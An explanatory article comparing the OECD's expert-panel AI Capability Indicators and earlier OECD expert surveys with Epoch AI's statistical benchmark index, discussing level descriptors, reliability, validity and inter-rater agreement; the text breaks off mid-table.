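# Expert panels and benchmark statistics as ways of assigning AI capability levels

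## What it means to place an AI system on a capability level

A capability level is one of a small number of ordered categories, such as level 3 of 5, that describe how capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Governments, AI laboratories and researchers use levels to tell people outside the field what current systems can do. Some ask experts to judge the systems against written descriptions or tests of human ability. Others combine a system's results on many benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, into one score. They then either publish the score itself or divide the range of scores into levels.

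The results can look very different. In June 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, reported that AI had reached level 3 of 5 for language. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, publishes an index with no upper limit. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150 on that index.

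When the OECD rated large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, at level 3 for language, it was claiming that they fit a written description of that level. Its experts wrote a description of what a system can do, called a level descriptor, for each of the five levels. The OECD's level 3 descriptor calls for a reliable grasp of meaning, some logic and problem solving, and a variety of languages. Level 5 describes a system that reproduces every aspect of human language ability. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the experts put LLMs at the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models of November 2024 reasoned poorly, invented facts and could not learn as they went along, but they had most of the other abilities in the level 3 descriptor, so the experts settled on 3.

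Epoch AI's score of 150 for GPT-5 is meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores, and does not correspond to any description of abilities. Epoch AI calls the absolute values meaningless. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (an older Anthropic model) at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 so that scores would fall in a convenient range. A model at 140 is halfway between those two in general capability, as far as the 41 benchmarks Epoch AI combines can measure it.

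Different people need these two statements. An official who reads that a model scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of general knowledge and reasoning, doesn't learn whether it could negotiate a contract. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* justifies the levels with roughly this complaint. The levels are intended for policy makers concerned with work and education, and the OECD has since matched them to the requirements of occupations to estimate which jobs AI might affect. But five levels are too coarse for a researcher who wants to know how fast AI is improving, since two models released a few months apart will usually share a level. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed the method behind Epoch's index for such researchers, who can use it to compare models from different years that were never tested on the same benchmark.

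### Three decisions behind any level

Assigning an AI system a capability level requires deciding what to measure, where the system stands, and where the boundaries between levels lie. Each of these decisions can be based on expert judgment or statistics.

Experts can choose what a capability level measures, or statistics can derive it from what benchmarks have in common. Three people wrote the OECD's language scale and chose six dimensions for it: the meaning a system can handle, its modes (speech or text, understanding or generation), the number of languages, access to knowledge, reasoning, and learning. LLMs' inability to learn as they went along counted against them only because learning was on the list. For the statistical approach, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) explains that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others.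 A single number can therefore summarise much of the pattern, and analysts may call that number general capability. The data determine what the number stands for, but only within the set of benchmarks that somebody collected. Epoch looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and still hard enough to separate the best models, and people can disagree about which ones qualify.

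When people contrast experts with statistics, most are thinking of how to decide where a system stands. A rater, meaning a person or a model who judges systems, can read the evidence and compare it with the descriptors. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* describes the OECD's experts as working this way, drawing on formal tests, competitions and analyses of individual systems, and filling the gaps with their own judgement. Ho and colleagues instead estimate the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, from one large table of scores. They use no rater at this step. Their calculation assumes that one number can represent a model's capabilities. They say this is "of course not the case", but adopt the assumption because it is simple.

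Boundaries between levels get the least attention, although they determined the result in the OECD's example. The OECD required a system to show *most* of the abilities at a level. If it had required *all* of them, the same experts with the same evidence would presumably have reported level 2. On a continuous scale, the boundary is a cut score, the point where one level ends and the next begins, like the pass mark in an exam. A panel can choose a cut score by discussing what a system just over the line should be able to do. A statistician can also propose one, for instance where there is a wide gap between scores, or so that a fixed share of models reaches the top level. Epoch draws no boundaries, so its score of 150 does not correspond to a level.

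Both methods combine human judgement with test results, so neither is purely subjective or objective. The OECD's panel relied on benchmark results where it had them, and every benchmark reflects the judgement of whoever wrote its questions and answer key. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that reading a score as evidence of capability requires some theory of what capability is, whether or not the reader states it. With a statistical method, people make much of the judgement earlier, when they choose the benchmarks and equations. The method then applies these to every model in the same way.

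### What a benchmark score contains

Both methods rely on benchmarks, so weaknesses in benchmarks affect both. The best known weakness is saturation, when the best systems score so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the scores of its five best models at a given time are statistically alike and are approaching the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. That score can be below 100 per cent because some benchmarks contain errors. If the leading scores cluster well below it, the benchmark has stagnated rather than saturated, and a better model could still score clearly higher.

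Benchmarks can also fail at the bottom of their range. Ho and colleagues point out that two early OpenAI models, GPT and GPT-2, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, even though GPT-2 was much more capable. They address this by joining easy and hard benchmarks into one long scale. The OECD instead describes levels in terms of human abilities, reasoning that these change little over time, while benchmarks are replaced.

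A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model during a test, which sets its tools, memory and number of attempts. On a task with many steps, the harness assembles the text that the model receives, interprets its output, passes requests to tools such as a web browser, handles errors, shortens the record when it grows too long, and determines when to stop (*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, 2026). The published score reflects all of these choices, but it is usually reported under the model's name alone. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing the same models in several harnesses if the aim is to judge the models, and treating the harness as part of the system if the aim is to judge a product as people will use it.

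Behind the scores lies the thing that evaluators actually want to know, which nobody can observe. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, compares the situation to psychology, where researchers infer intelligence or extraversion from answers to test items. A quantity of this kind, inferred from a pattern of scores, is a latent ability. There is more than one way to infer it. Classical test theory, which Jo and Wilson trace to the early twentieth century, supposes that

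observed score = true score + random error,

so that averaging over many questions brings the evaluator closer to the true score. Every question counts equally. Item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models from educational testing, estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions on one scale. Under IRT, two models with the same number of correct answers can receive different abilities, because some questions reveal more about ability than others. Both are defensible, and they can disagree about the same set of answers.

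### Ordered categories and meaningful distances

The OECD's levels are ordered categories. Their numbers show only the order, so the step from level 2 to level 3 might be small and the step from 3 to 4 enormous. *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* (2026), a paper on the analysis of questionnaire data, warns that numbering such categories leads people to treat them as measurements and to take averages that have no clear meaning. Labelling the levels A to E would give the same information and make this mistake less likely. The warning applies to averaging the OECD's levels across domains. It also applies to calculating the gap between the level an occupation requires and the level AI has reached, since a numerical gap depends on an assumption about how far apart the levels are.

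Temperature shows what a stronger scale requires. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) describes choosing familiar reference points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and then defining which operations on the numbers are meaningful. Differences are meaningful on the Celsius scale, so warming from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as warming from 20 to 30. But because the zero is arbitrary, ratios are not meaningful, and 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

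Epoch's index is meant to work like the Celsius scale, with two well-known models as its fixed points instead of the freezing and boiling points of water. In theory, a gain of 10 points means the same anywhere on the index, but GPT-5's score of 150 does not make it 15 per cent more capable than a model at 130. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the equal steps depend on the curve Epoch assumes between capability and benchmark scores, and that other curves could fit the data as well while stretching some steps and shrinking others. The essay also concedes that changing the curve would leave the broad picture much the same. It is probably sensible to trust the order of well-separated models, treat large differences as informative, and put little weight on the exact size of small ones.

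### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistent a measurement's results are when it is repeated with other raters, questions or runs. A kitchen scale is reliable if it shows 500 grams each time a cook weighs the same bag of flour. Validity is how well a measurement captures what its makers claim it measures. A written test on traffic rules may rank learner drivers in the same order every time and still be poor evidence of who can drive well on a motorway in the rain.

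Much of an AI system's output varies by chance, so the simplest check on reliability is what *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) calls a rerun, which repeats the same tasks with the same model in the same harness, with nothing changed. The model will fail some tasks that it passed the first time. Other errors recur in every run. Jo and Wilson note that a model's success can depend on how a question is phrased, and that benchmarks in practice give each question a single phrasing. A model that fails a question because of its wording will tend to fail it in every run, so its score will look stable while understating what it can do.

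Some claims need a more reliable and valid test than others. If one pupil beats another on a maths test, the first is probably better at maths, even if the test is mediocre. Saying *how much* better requires a test whose marks track mathematical ability almost exactly. Assigning AI systems to levels requires less reliability and validity than measuring how far apart they are, which is an argument for using levels. But a system near a boundary can still land on either side of it by chance.

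### Four tests for comparing the methods

Reliability is one of four tests by which expert panels and statistical scores can be compared. In practice, a method is reliable if a second panel, or a second selection of benchmarks, would have assigned the same level.

Transparency is how easily an outsider can follow how the evidence led to a capability level. Outsiders can recompute a score if its code and data are published, and they can dispute a panel's reasoning if the panel publishes its reasons. If a panel publishes only its verdict, they can do neither.

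Speed of updating is the time between a change in what AI can do and a change in the published level. The OECD's ratings described systems about seven months old on the day of publication. Ho and colleagues report that fitting their statistical model takes a few seconds, but someone must first run the new AI model on enough benchmarks. Someone must also build harder benchmarks when the old ones saturate.

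The remaining test is how much the result depends on who did the judging. The usual measure is inter-rater agreement, the degree to which separate raters give the same judgement on the same question. The OECD acknowledges that many researchers may not accept its ratings. A computed score has no raters in its final step, but people who disagree about which benchmarks to include will get different scores.

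A method can gain on one of these tests at the expense of another. A panel that talks until everyone agrees will report less disagreement, but outsiders will not see how much its members disagreed at first. Epoch recalculates all its scores together when new results arrive, which keeps the index current, but a model's score can then change even if nobody has retested it. Validity is not one of the four tests because there is no independent measure of AI capability to check a level against. Arguments about validity therefore tend to return to the decision about what to measure.

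### The best systems in existence, or one named model

The OECD rates the highest level at which AI of any kind performs robustly in a domain, so its level 3 for language doesn't refer to a particular product. The leading system changes with the domain. LLMs lead on language, older rule-based programs lead on problem solving, and the OECD's example for creativity is AlphaZero, Google's game-playing system. Together, the nine ratings don't describe any existing system. Epoch, by contrast, scores named models and even specific settings of them. Its score of 150 is for GPT-5 with reasoning effort set to "high".

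Readers can identify the best system from ratings of individual models, but they can't work out a particular model's level from a rating of the best systems. This limitation hardly matters to a ministry planning school curricula, since employers will be free to choose the strongest tool for each task. A hospital considering one particular assistant, or a regulator reviewing one release, needs a rating of that system. Raters can use the same descriptors for both kinds of rating, provided they say which kind they are giving. The OECD's language chapter rates the state of the art and then places ChatGPT's model and Apple's Siri on the scale individually.

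## How the OECD's experts place AI on nine five-level scales

The OECD spent five years developing its nine scales, called the AI Capability Indicators, with help from more than 50 outside experts. It released them in June 2025 as a beta version. For 25 years the OECD has also run the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which compares the skills of 15-year-olds. The team behind the indicators hopes they will lead to "a PISA for AI", a set of tests that show whether AI can do what people need to do at school and at work.

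### Building the scales

Economists who study automation often split occupations into tasks and estimate which ones AI can perform. The OECD instead based its scales on nine human abilities, because a modern economy contains thousands or tens of thousands of tasks and a single task usually requires several skills that AI may have to very different degrees. Language, vision, creativity, problem solving and social interaction each have a scale. Another scale covers knowledge, learning and memory, and another covers critical thinking and metacognition, the ability to judge one's own knowledge and reasoning. The remaining two concern robots. Manipulation means handling physical objects, and robotic intelligence means combining perception, movement and thought to act independently in the world. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness, which it left out of the beta but included in a companion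 technical report.

A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on the scales. Each scale has its own authors. The OECD names fourteen for social interaction, three each for language and vision, and one each for the manipulation scale and the "knowledge, learning and memory" scale.

The experts identified what makes each ability hard for AI and described the five levels in those terms. On the manipulation scale, which Elena Messina wrote, tasks get harder as the objects become more awkward, the surroundings more cluttered and the deadlines tighter. A level 1 robot moves cereal boxes in a warehouse from positions that someone has taught it. At level 2 it can pick toy blocks off a table and put them away, at level 3 it can set a table for a meal, at level 4 it can unload a dishwasher, and at level 5 it can help a person get dressed. All nine scales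 run from problems that researchers solved long ago to a full match for human ability. The OECD wanted each level to differ in kind from the one below, not just in speed or accuracy.

The experts then had to link the levels to evidence about real systems. Ideally, people and AI systems would take the same tests, but few such tests exist, and the evidence the experts found varied enormously between abilities. Language has thousands of tests. The experts on that scale sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task into which researchers divide the field, such as translation and question answering, and looked at one or more major benchmarks for each. For metacognition, José Hernández-Orallo and Kexin-Jiang Chen took three benchmarks from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They estimated how much metacognition and critical thinking each question demands and compared these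 estimates with how current LLMs performed. Christian Lebiere related AI systems to the knowledge scale by studying what kinds of information their design let them store, retrieve and learn. The robotic intelligence team read the literature and held workshops and interviews to find out what researchers agreed on. The OECD acknowledges that no comprehensive benchmark existed for creativity, so the experts collected examples of what current systems had produced.

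Evidence also becomes scarcer towards the top of each scale. Messina found 11 benchmark tasks for manipulation, but no benchmark that covers level 4 or 5 comprehensively. Where the higher levels lacked solid measures, the OECD relied on its experts' estimates.

In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the result. Some judged whether the whole framework was comprehensive, while others judged individual scales in their own fields. The OECD revised the scales in response. Its main report doesn't list the changes, but its technical report addresses the initial feedback.

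### Who decided the ratings, and by what rule

The OECD's main report attributes the ratings to "our experts" as a group. In the chapter that sets out the scales in full, however, the passages on AI's current level appear under the names of each scale's authors, so the people who wrote a scale seem to have also placed AI on it. The OECD thanks 33 people for developing the indicators and another 33 for reviews or advice, but does not record who rated what.

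The OECD also does not explain in its main report whether the experts rated systems independently before comparing notes, or how they settled differences. It includes no measure of inter-rater agreement in that report and refers readers to the technical report for a fuller account of its methods. In earlier studies, the OECD asked experts to rate AI on tests of human skills, which made it possible to compare their answers. The lack of such a comparison matters most for the two scales with a single author. A second robotics specialist might have chosen level 3 for manipulation based on the same evidence, and nothing in the main report shows how likely that is.

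The rule for assigning a level also changes between chapters. In the overview, the OECD requires a system to show *most* aspects of a level consistently and reliably. In the methods chapter, it says AI at a given level can simulate *all* aspects of the ability up to that level, although any specific system may lack some. The experts seem to have applied the "most" rule. The two rules could be compatible if the second is about the field as a whole, with one system supplying what another lacks, but for the language rating the OECD names no other system that makes up for what LLMs lacked.

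The reasoning is easiest to follow for vision. Robert Fisher, Anthony Cohn and Christopher Lochhead sampled 120 applications from a database of more than 600, favouring those that worked fairly robustly, and placed each one on the scale. Half were at level 2, a substantial number at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also broke vision down into 32 component skills, such as locating objects and analysing motion, and collected judgements of AI's level on each from their own literature review, a survey of computer scientists, and ChatGPT 4o. A third of the skills were at level 2 and a small number at level 4. From the applications and the skill ratings, they concluded that level 3 was the highest level at which AI performed robustly.

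The OECD rates the best robust performance it can find, so a typical vision application was one level below the rating for vision. A few systems had level 4 abilities, but they didn't raise the rating to 4 because, according to the OECD, their performance was not reliable enough. The OECD doesn't define how reliable a system has to be. A numerical threshold, such as the share of attempts that must succeed, would let others apply the same rule.

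### The nine ratings

The table shows the ratings, all of which describe the state of the art in November 2024.

| Ability | Level (1 to 5) | Systems the OECD cites | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | LLMs such as GPT-4o | Benchmarks for about 20 types of language task |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's AIBO robot | Analyses of well-known systems; few benchmarks |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based planning and checking programs | Benchmarks, adaptable human tests, example systems |
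| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero | Examples of systems' output |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | The most advanced LLMs | Three BIG-bench benchmarks, plus general ones for contrast |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | LLMs and related generative AI | Analysis of systems' design |
| Vision | 3 | Leading computer vision systems | 120 applications and 32 component skills |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robotic arms in factories | 11 benchmark tasks |
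| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Literature, workshops and interviews |

These ratings are now almost two years old. The OECD left "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1 for its next edition. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. The experts did consider an early one, the preview of OpenAI's o1, but the OECD reports that they found it too brittle for level 3 in problem solving.

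Two systems at the same level can have very different abilities. GPT-4o reached level 2 for social interaction mainly because of its strong social memory, although it has no body and no sense of identity. AIBO, also at level 2, has a body, basic perception and a basic identity, but is much worse than GPT-4o at solving social problems. A care home looking for a companion for its residents would learn very little from their shared level.

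### Language models at the boundary of level 3

The language rating was close, and how close depends on the version of the level 3 descriptor. The full version requires a reliable grasp of meaning, some reasoning and a variety of languages. It also requires knowledge drawn from many collections of text, the ability to handle most forms of input and output, and improvement through fine-tuning (further training after the main training run).

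LLMs easily met several of these. The OECD credits them with excellent world knowledge, command of many languages and improvement through fine-tuning. The weaknesses it lists include an inability to learn dynamically, meaning while in use. This is a strange objection to level 3, because continuous learning first appears in the level 4 descriptor. The only learning that level 3 requires is fine-tuning, which the OECD lists among LLMs' strengths.

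The reasoning requirement is harder to assess because the OECD worded it in two ways. The full descriptor for level 3 requires "some forms of" logic and social reasoning, which the models of 2024 arguably had. On that wording, the level 3 rating looks fairly safe, and the main reason for doubt is hallucination (the presentation of false information as fact). The summary table, which most policy makers will read first, instead describes "advanced" logical and social reasoning, which the experts themselves said the models lacked. A rater who had only the summary could reasonably have chosen level 2.

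### AlphaZero and the creativity scale

Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi built the lower levels of the creativity scale from three properties of creative work. Level 1 output is valuable but imitative, like that of a cover band. Level 2 output is also novel, and level 3 output is also surprising. The higher levels add qualities of the creator, such as intentions and the ability to assess its own work.

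The experts placed AlphaZero at level 3 because its play was surprising. It learned chess and similar board games by playing against itself, with no human games to copy, and it found efficient, unexpected strategies that were not rearrangements of what people had done before. AlphaZero fits the rest of the descriptor less clearly. A level 3 system also applies its skills to new tasks and combines ideas from different domains, but AlphaZero only plays board games. The experts presumably gave surprise more weight than breadth. This is defensible, since Franceschelli and Musolesi treat value, novelty and surprise as the core of creativity, but another panel could have chosen differently.

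The OECD considered LLMs "typical level 2 systems". It reasoned that they generate text from probabilities learned from existing human writing, and so cannot produce anything substantially different from existing human knowledge. This is an inference from how LLMs work. Testing it would require collecting their output and checking how often experts in the relevant field found it surprising.

The rating for LLMs is also less certain in the OECD's full chapter than in the overview. Franceschelli and Musolesi first write that novelty and surprise are apparent in recent foundation models, the large general-purpose models that include LLMs. In the next paragraph, they write that most generative systems, "such as LLMs", struggle to surprise. These passages could support either level 2 or level 3 for LLMs. The overall creativity rating is 3 either way because of AlphaZero, but the table doesn't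 show that the OECD put LLMs a level lower.

### Weak points in the design

All nine ratings are 2 or 3, and the OECD explains that this follows indirectly from how it built the scales. The experts described the main steps from past achievements to full human ability, with what AI had already achieved at the lower levels and what remained difficult at levels 4 and 5. Current AI will nearly always end up near the middle of such a scale. A panel drawing up similar scales in 2014 would probably have put fluent translation near the top and still rated the AI of its day at 2 or 3. The similarity of the nine ratings is therefore not a discovery about AI, and the ratings are informative mainly through the descriptors attached to them.

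The same number can also mean different things on different scales, most clearly in how they treat hallucination. Systems overcome it at level 5 of the knowledge scale. Critical thinking appears at level 5 of the language scale, but systems critically evaluate their own knowledge at level 3 of the metacognition scale. If a developer eliminated hallucination tomorrow, AI might move up a level on metacognition, while on knowledge it would meet part of the level 5 descriptor before reaching level 4. The OECD attributes these differences to its experts' different views of how hard the problem is, and says it may need to harmonise the scales in later versions. Until it does, readers can't conclude from the numbers alone that AI is better at language than at metacognition.

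Human baselines also vary between scales. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. Level 4 creativity matches the general population, while level 5 matches world-class creators and includes writing an international bestseller. Level 5 vision, however, is the eyesight most people have. The OECD concludes that AI is "still well behind humans across all scales", but nearly all humans would also fall short of level 5 for creativity.

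The experts also seem to have judged what counts as "most aspects" of a level differently on different scales. Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen, who wrote the problem-solving scale, found that LLMs could understand problems described in everyday language, which is a level 3 ability, but the kinds of problem they could handle reliably were closer to level 1. The OECD rated LLMs at level 1 overall. So the weakest dimension determined the result for problem solving, whereas for language LLMs reached level 3 despite their weak reasoning. This difference may be justified, because a system that understands a problem but can't solve it is a poor problem solver, while one that reasons poorly can still use language well. But it means giving some dimensions more weight than others, and the OECD would need to publish those weights for anyone else to apply them.

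### The OECD's case for expert judgement

The best argument for the OECD's approach is that it covers abilities for which benchmarks provide little evidence, such as social interaction, creativity and the upper levels of manipulation. These abilities matter for much of teaching, design and care work, and governments planning for those occupations can't wait until researchers have built good tests. An informed estimate is more useful to them than no rating, as long as they can tell which ratings are estimates. The OECD's full chapter describes the evidence for each scale, but its summary table doesn't distinguish the 3 for language, which is based on benchmarks for about 20 types of task, from the 3 for creativity, which relies on examples.

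The OECD also argues that human abilities are a stable reference point, which is valuable for scales like the one for language. The OECD's experts note that performance on a shared language test often corresponds to one of the scale's levels, but that the level can change when researchers make the test harder, whereas a descriptor such as "unloads a dishwasher" will still mean the same in ten years. However, the OECD invites researchers to help it align the scales with the latest developments. If it rewrites the descriptors as AI improves, a future level 3 won't be comparable with the level 3 of 2024. It could avoid this by keeping the old descriptors alongside the new ones, or by rating a few older systems again on each new version.

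The OECD's other main argument is readability, and its descriptors for the physical scales are clearly readable. Anyone can picture a robot that sets a table and see that it would be more useful in a restaurant than one that only moves boxes. The examples work less well for language and creativity. Dialogue is a typical task for level 4 language, yet the OECD rated the model behind ChatGPT, a dialogue system, at level 3. One example of level 4 creativity is a humorous and personal wedding speech, which many people had asked LLMs to write by 2024. The OECD would presumably answer that an LLM could write such a speech, but not consistently to the standard it had in mind. The example doesn't state that standard, so lay readers may conclude either that the experts underrated LLMs or that the levels are easier to reach than they are.

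### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check much of this because the OECD publishes every descriptor, the dimensions behind each scale, the authors' names, and a summary of the evidence they used. Readers can see from this material that level 3 language doesn't require dynamic learning, or that AlphaZero lacks the breadth that level 3 creativity requires. Another group could also use the same descriptors to rate the same systems, which would be the most direct way to find out how reliable the ratings are.

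It is harder to retrace how the experts got from the evidence to a single level. For metacognition, the full chapter puts LLMs at "levels 2-3", while the overview puts them at 2, and the main report doesn't explain how the range became one level. The OECD cites GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in support of this rating, and both are older than the GPT-4o it cites for language and social interaction. A later model could have done better on the same three benchmarks, so the rating may not describe the best systems of November 2024.

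The OECD's main report includes almost nothing about disagreement among the experts. Apart from describing language as a threshold case, the OECD doesn't indicate which of the nine ratings its experts found hardest to agree on. A robotics researcher who thinks AI deserved level 3 for manipulation can challenge Messina's descriptors and her choice of benchmarks, but would have to look beyond the main report to learn whether any of the 25 reviewers had made the same objection.

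## How far expert raters agree, and how often they prove right

The OECD's main report on its 2025 indicators gives no figures on how far its experts agreed, but earlier OECD studies do. Between 2016 and 2022, the OECD asked computer scientists whether AI could answer real test questions written for adults and teenagers, and recorded each expert's answers. The AI systems they judged are long out of date, but the findings about the raters still matter, because a panel today would face many of the same difficulties.

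### Two panels rate the same adult skills test

The first two studies used the Survey of Adult Skills, which the OECD runs under the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC). It tests how well people aged 16 to 65 handle everyday reading and arithmetic, such as finding a fact in a job advert or working out a travel claim. In 2016, 11 computer scientists met for two days and judged whether AI could solve each question, answering yes, maybe or no. In December 2021, 11 experts, six of them from the first panel, rated 57 literacy and 56 numeracy questions in an online survey.

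In the second study, described in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023), the OECD asked experts, "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out this task?" They could answer 0 per cent (no), 25, 50 (maybe), 75, 100 (yes) or "don't know". They were to imagine a research team with one year and up to US$1 million to adapt existing techniques to the test. The OECD had changed the scale because some experts in 2016 used "maybe" when they were truly unsure, while others used it for a hesitant yes.

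To combine the ratings, the OECD counted 0 and 25 as no and 75 and 100 as yes, and left out the rest. It treated a question as one AI could solve if more than half of the remaining experts said yes. AI's score was the share of questions it could solve by this rule, among those with a majority either way.

Under this rule, AI's literacy score rose from 55 per cent in 2016 to 80 per cent in 2021, which fits the arrival of large language models between those years. Its numeracy score fell from about 80 per cent to 66 per cent over the same period. The OECD calls this fall implausible, and a change in the ratings is a likelier explanation than a decline in AI's ability.

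The full panel's ratings suggest that AI got worse at numeracy between 2016 and 2021, partly because of who was on the panel. The ratings of the six experts who took part both times suggest that it got much better. Their score on questions of level 3 difficulty, for example, rose from 54 to 93 per cent. Four of the six gave higher ratings than before, and one stayed near the top of the scale. The sixth, Vasile Rus, said yes in 70 per cent of his definite answers in 2016 but in only 2 per cent in 2021. He explained that he had pictured a much more general system the second time.

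The literacy result is more reliable, since ratings rose both for the full panels and among the six returning experts. But 11 people is a small sample. The OECD compared the two panels' average literacy ratings and found p = 0.08, meaning that chance alone would produce a rise this large about 8 times in 100. The OECD calls this significant, although researchers usually require 5 in 100 or fewer.

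### Where "57 to 88 per cent of adults" comes from

The OECD's best-known numeracy finding from 2021 is that AI could outperform 57 to 88 per cent of adults. The two figures come from separate comparisons, so the range is not a margin of error. PIAAC places adults on proficiency levels, and the OECD compared AI's score with the scores of adults at each level. On the easy and intermediate questions, AI scored most like adults at level 2, and 57 per cent of adults are at that level or below. On the harder questions, it scored most like adults at level 3, and 88 per cent are at that level or below.

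Both percentages include the adults whom AI would only match. The lower one also does not show AI's expected weakness on the easiest questions. The experts expected AI to solve 67 per cent of these, while adults at level 2 can solve 89 per cent. An AI with these scores would do worse than many people on the easy questions even though it would do better than them on the hard ones.

The more serious problem is that the experts agreed so little. Their numeracy ratings differed so much that the OECD recruited four specialists in AI and mathematical reasoning in September 2022, which brought the panel to 15. Five of the 15 thought AI could solve at most about a fifth of the test, and four thought it could solve at least four-fifths. The majority on each question had 62 per cent of the votes on average, and the OECD notes that a single vote often decided the result. A two-thirds majority rule would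 have produced a verdict on only 18 of the 56 questions.

The range of 57 to 88 per cent does not reflect this disagreement, because it compares adults with a single set of AI ratings decided by narrow majority votes. If the OECD had calculated it separately for each expert, the results would have run from an AI that outperforms few adults to one that outperforms nearly all of them.

### Agreement beyond chance

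A majority of 62 per cent sounds like modest agreement, but even people who guess will often agree. Statisticians correct for this by asking how much agreement chance would have produced. The most common correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

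Suppose two raters each say that AI can solve 85 of 100 questions, and they give the same answer on 80. Chance alone could produce most of that agreement. Two people who each said yes to 85 questions picked at random would both say yes 72.25 per cent of the time (0.85 × 0.85) and both say no 2.25 per cent of the time (0.15 × 0.15), so they would agree on 74.5 per cent of the questions on average. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

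Kappa is low because the raters mostly disagreed about which questions AI could not solve. Each named 15, but only five were on both lists. If each rater had said yes to half of the questions and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.60, because less agreement would be expected by chance. A percentage of agreement therefore means little unless readers also know how often the raters said yes.

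For the PIAAC ratings, the OECD reports the average size of the majority, without correcting for chance. About 12 per cent of the numeracy ratings were "maybe" or "don't know", which leaves around 13 votes per question. As a rough comparison, if 13 people voted by tossing coins, the larger side would have 61 per cent of the votes on average, close to the 62 per cent that the OECD found.

Most of the experts had a consistent view of AI, and each of the two extreme groups gave nearly the same answer to every question. These groups largely cancelled each other out, so the verdict on a question depended on the six experts in between. The panel's votes therefore contain very little information about which numeracy questions AI could solve.

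In literacy, the average majority was 78 per cent, which the OECD describes as high consensus. This is weaker evidence of consensus than it seems, because the raters said yes much more often than no, which raises the agreement expected by chance. With about nine votes per question, coin tossing would give an average majority of 64 per cent, but nine people who each said yes to a random three-quarters of the questions would give about 76 per cent. The literacy ratings are still more believable than the numeracy ratings, because they varied sensibly with difficulty, with very few noes on the easiest questions and more on the hard ones.

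### What the experts disagreed about

Most of the disagreement was about what "AI can solve this" means. The OECD told the experts to imagine one system for the whole literacy test and another for the whole numeracy test. Some did, and asked whether any system could handle the full variety of texts, tables, maps and pictures. Others treated each question as a separate engineering problem, and asked whether a team could train a system for that type of question. The second group gave higher ratings.

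One numeracy question showed a travel log and asked what a salesperson could claim for her last trip, at a fixed rate per mile plus a daily allowance. The optimists argued that a team with enough similar tables could train a system to do this. The pessimists accepted that, but doubted that the same system could also solve the other 55 questions. The two groups gave opposite ratings, but according to the OECD, both seemed to agree that narrow solutions were feasible and that general mathematical ability was still out of reach.

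The literacy panel split in a similar way over a question with two bar charts. Experts also argued over whether a computer could click on an answer, and whether the imaginary budget was realistic. Some said a budget of more than $10 million would be enough to build a system that mastered the literacy test. Others replied that such a system required advances nobody had yet made, so money was not the obstacle.

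Another difficulty is that tests for humans take some abilities for granted. Most adults can easily answer one question that asks them to count packaged bottles in a picture. In 2016, the experts gave AI their lowest numeracy rating on this question, because the packaging hid many of the bottles from the image recognition software of the time. Their rating was probably right, but it reflected AI's image recognition rather than its numeracy. This is a problem of validity, and it would remain even if every expert had agreed.

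The experts' confidence was a poor guide to these problems. They answered "maybe" or "don't know" in 20 per cent of the literacy ratings but only 12 per cent of the numeracy ratings, even though they disagreed more about numeracy. Each expert may have been quite certain of the answer to the question as he or she understood it.

### School science and occupational tasks

In 2022, the OECD tried a different design, asking experts how confident they were that AI could answer each of 20 published science questions from PISA, its test for 15-year-olds. Twelve experts from the PIAAC studies rated the questions and discussed them, as before. The OECD also approached 189 new computer scientists, of whom 63 showed interest and 33 completed the survey. These new experts worked alone and could give any confidence rating from 0 to 100.

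The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) combines these ratings by averaging them instead of counting votes. The 12 familiar experts were 78 per cent confident that AI could solve the easy questions, 62 per cent for the medium ones and 56 per cent for the hard ones. The 33 newcomers gave 73, 53 and 45 per cent. Both groups were less confident about harder questions, and the newcomers were less confident than the familiar experts at every level.

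An average uses every expert's opinion, while a majority vote discards the minority's. But averages are easy to misread. If half of a panel is certain that AI can solve a question and half is certain that it can't, the average is 50 per cent, the same as if everyone were unsure. The OECD's overall figure for science, 61 per cent, is the experts' average confidence that AI could solve the questions, not the share of questions they expected it to solve.

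The table compares the studies, and its last column shows how much the experts differed in their overall view of AI. The OECD calculated each expert's average rating and then the standard deviation of those averages, which is roughly how far a typical expert's average was from the group's.

| Study | Experts | Scale | Rule for combining ratings | Standard deviation between experts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
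| PIAAC literacy, 2016 and 2021 | 11 each time | Yes, maybe, no; then five steps | Majority vote | 14.5 to 17.3 |
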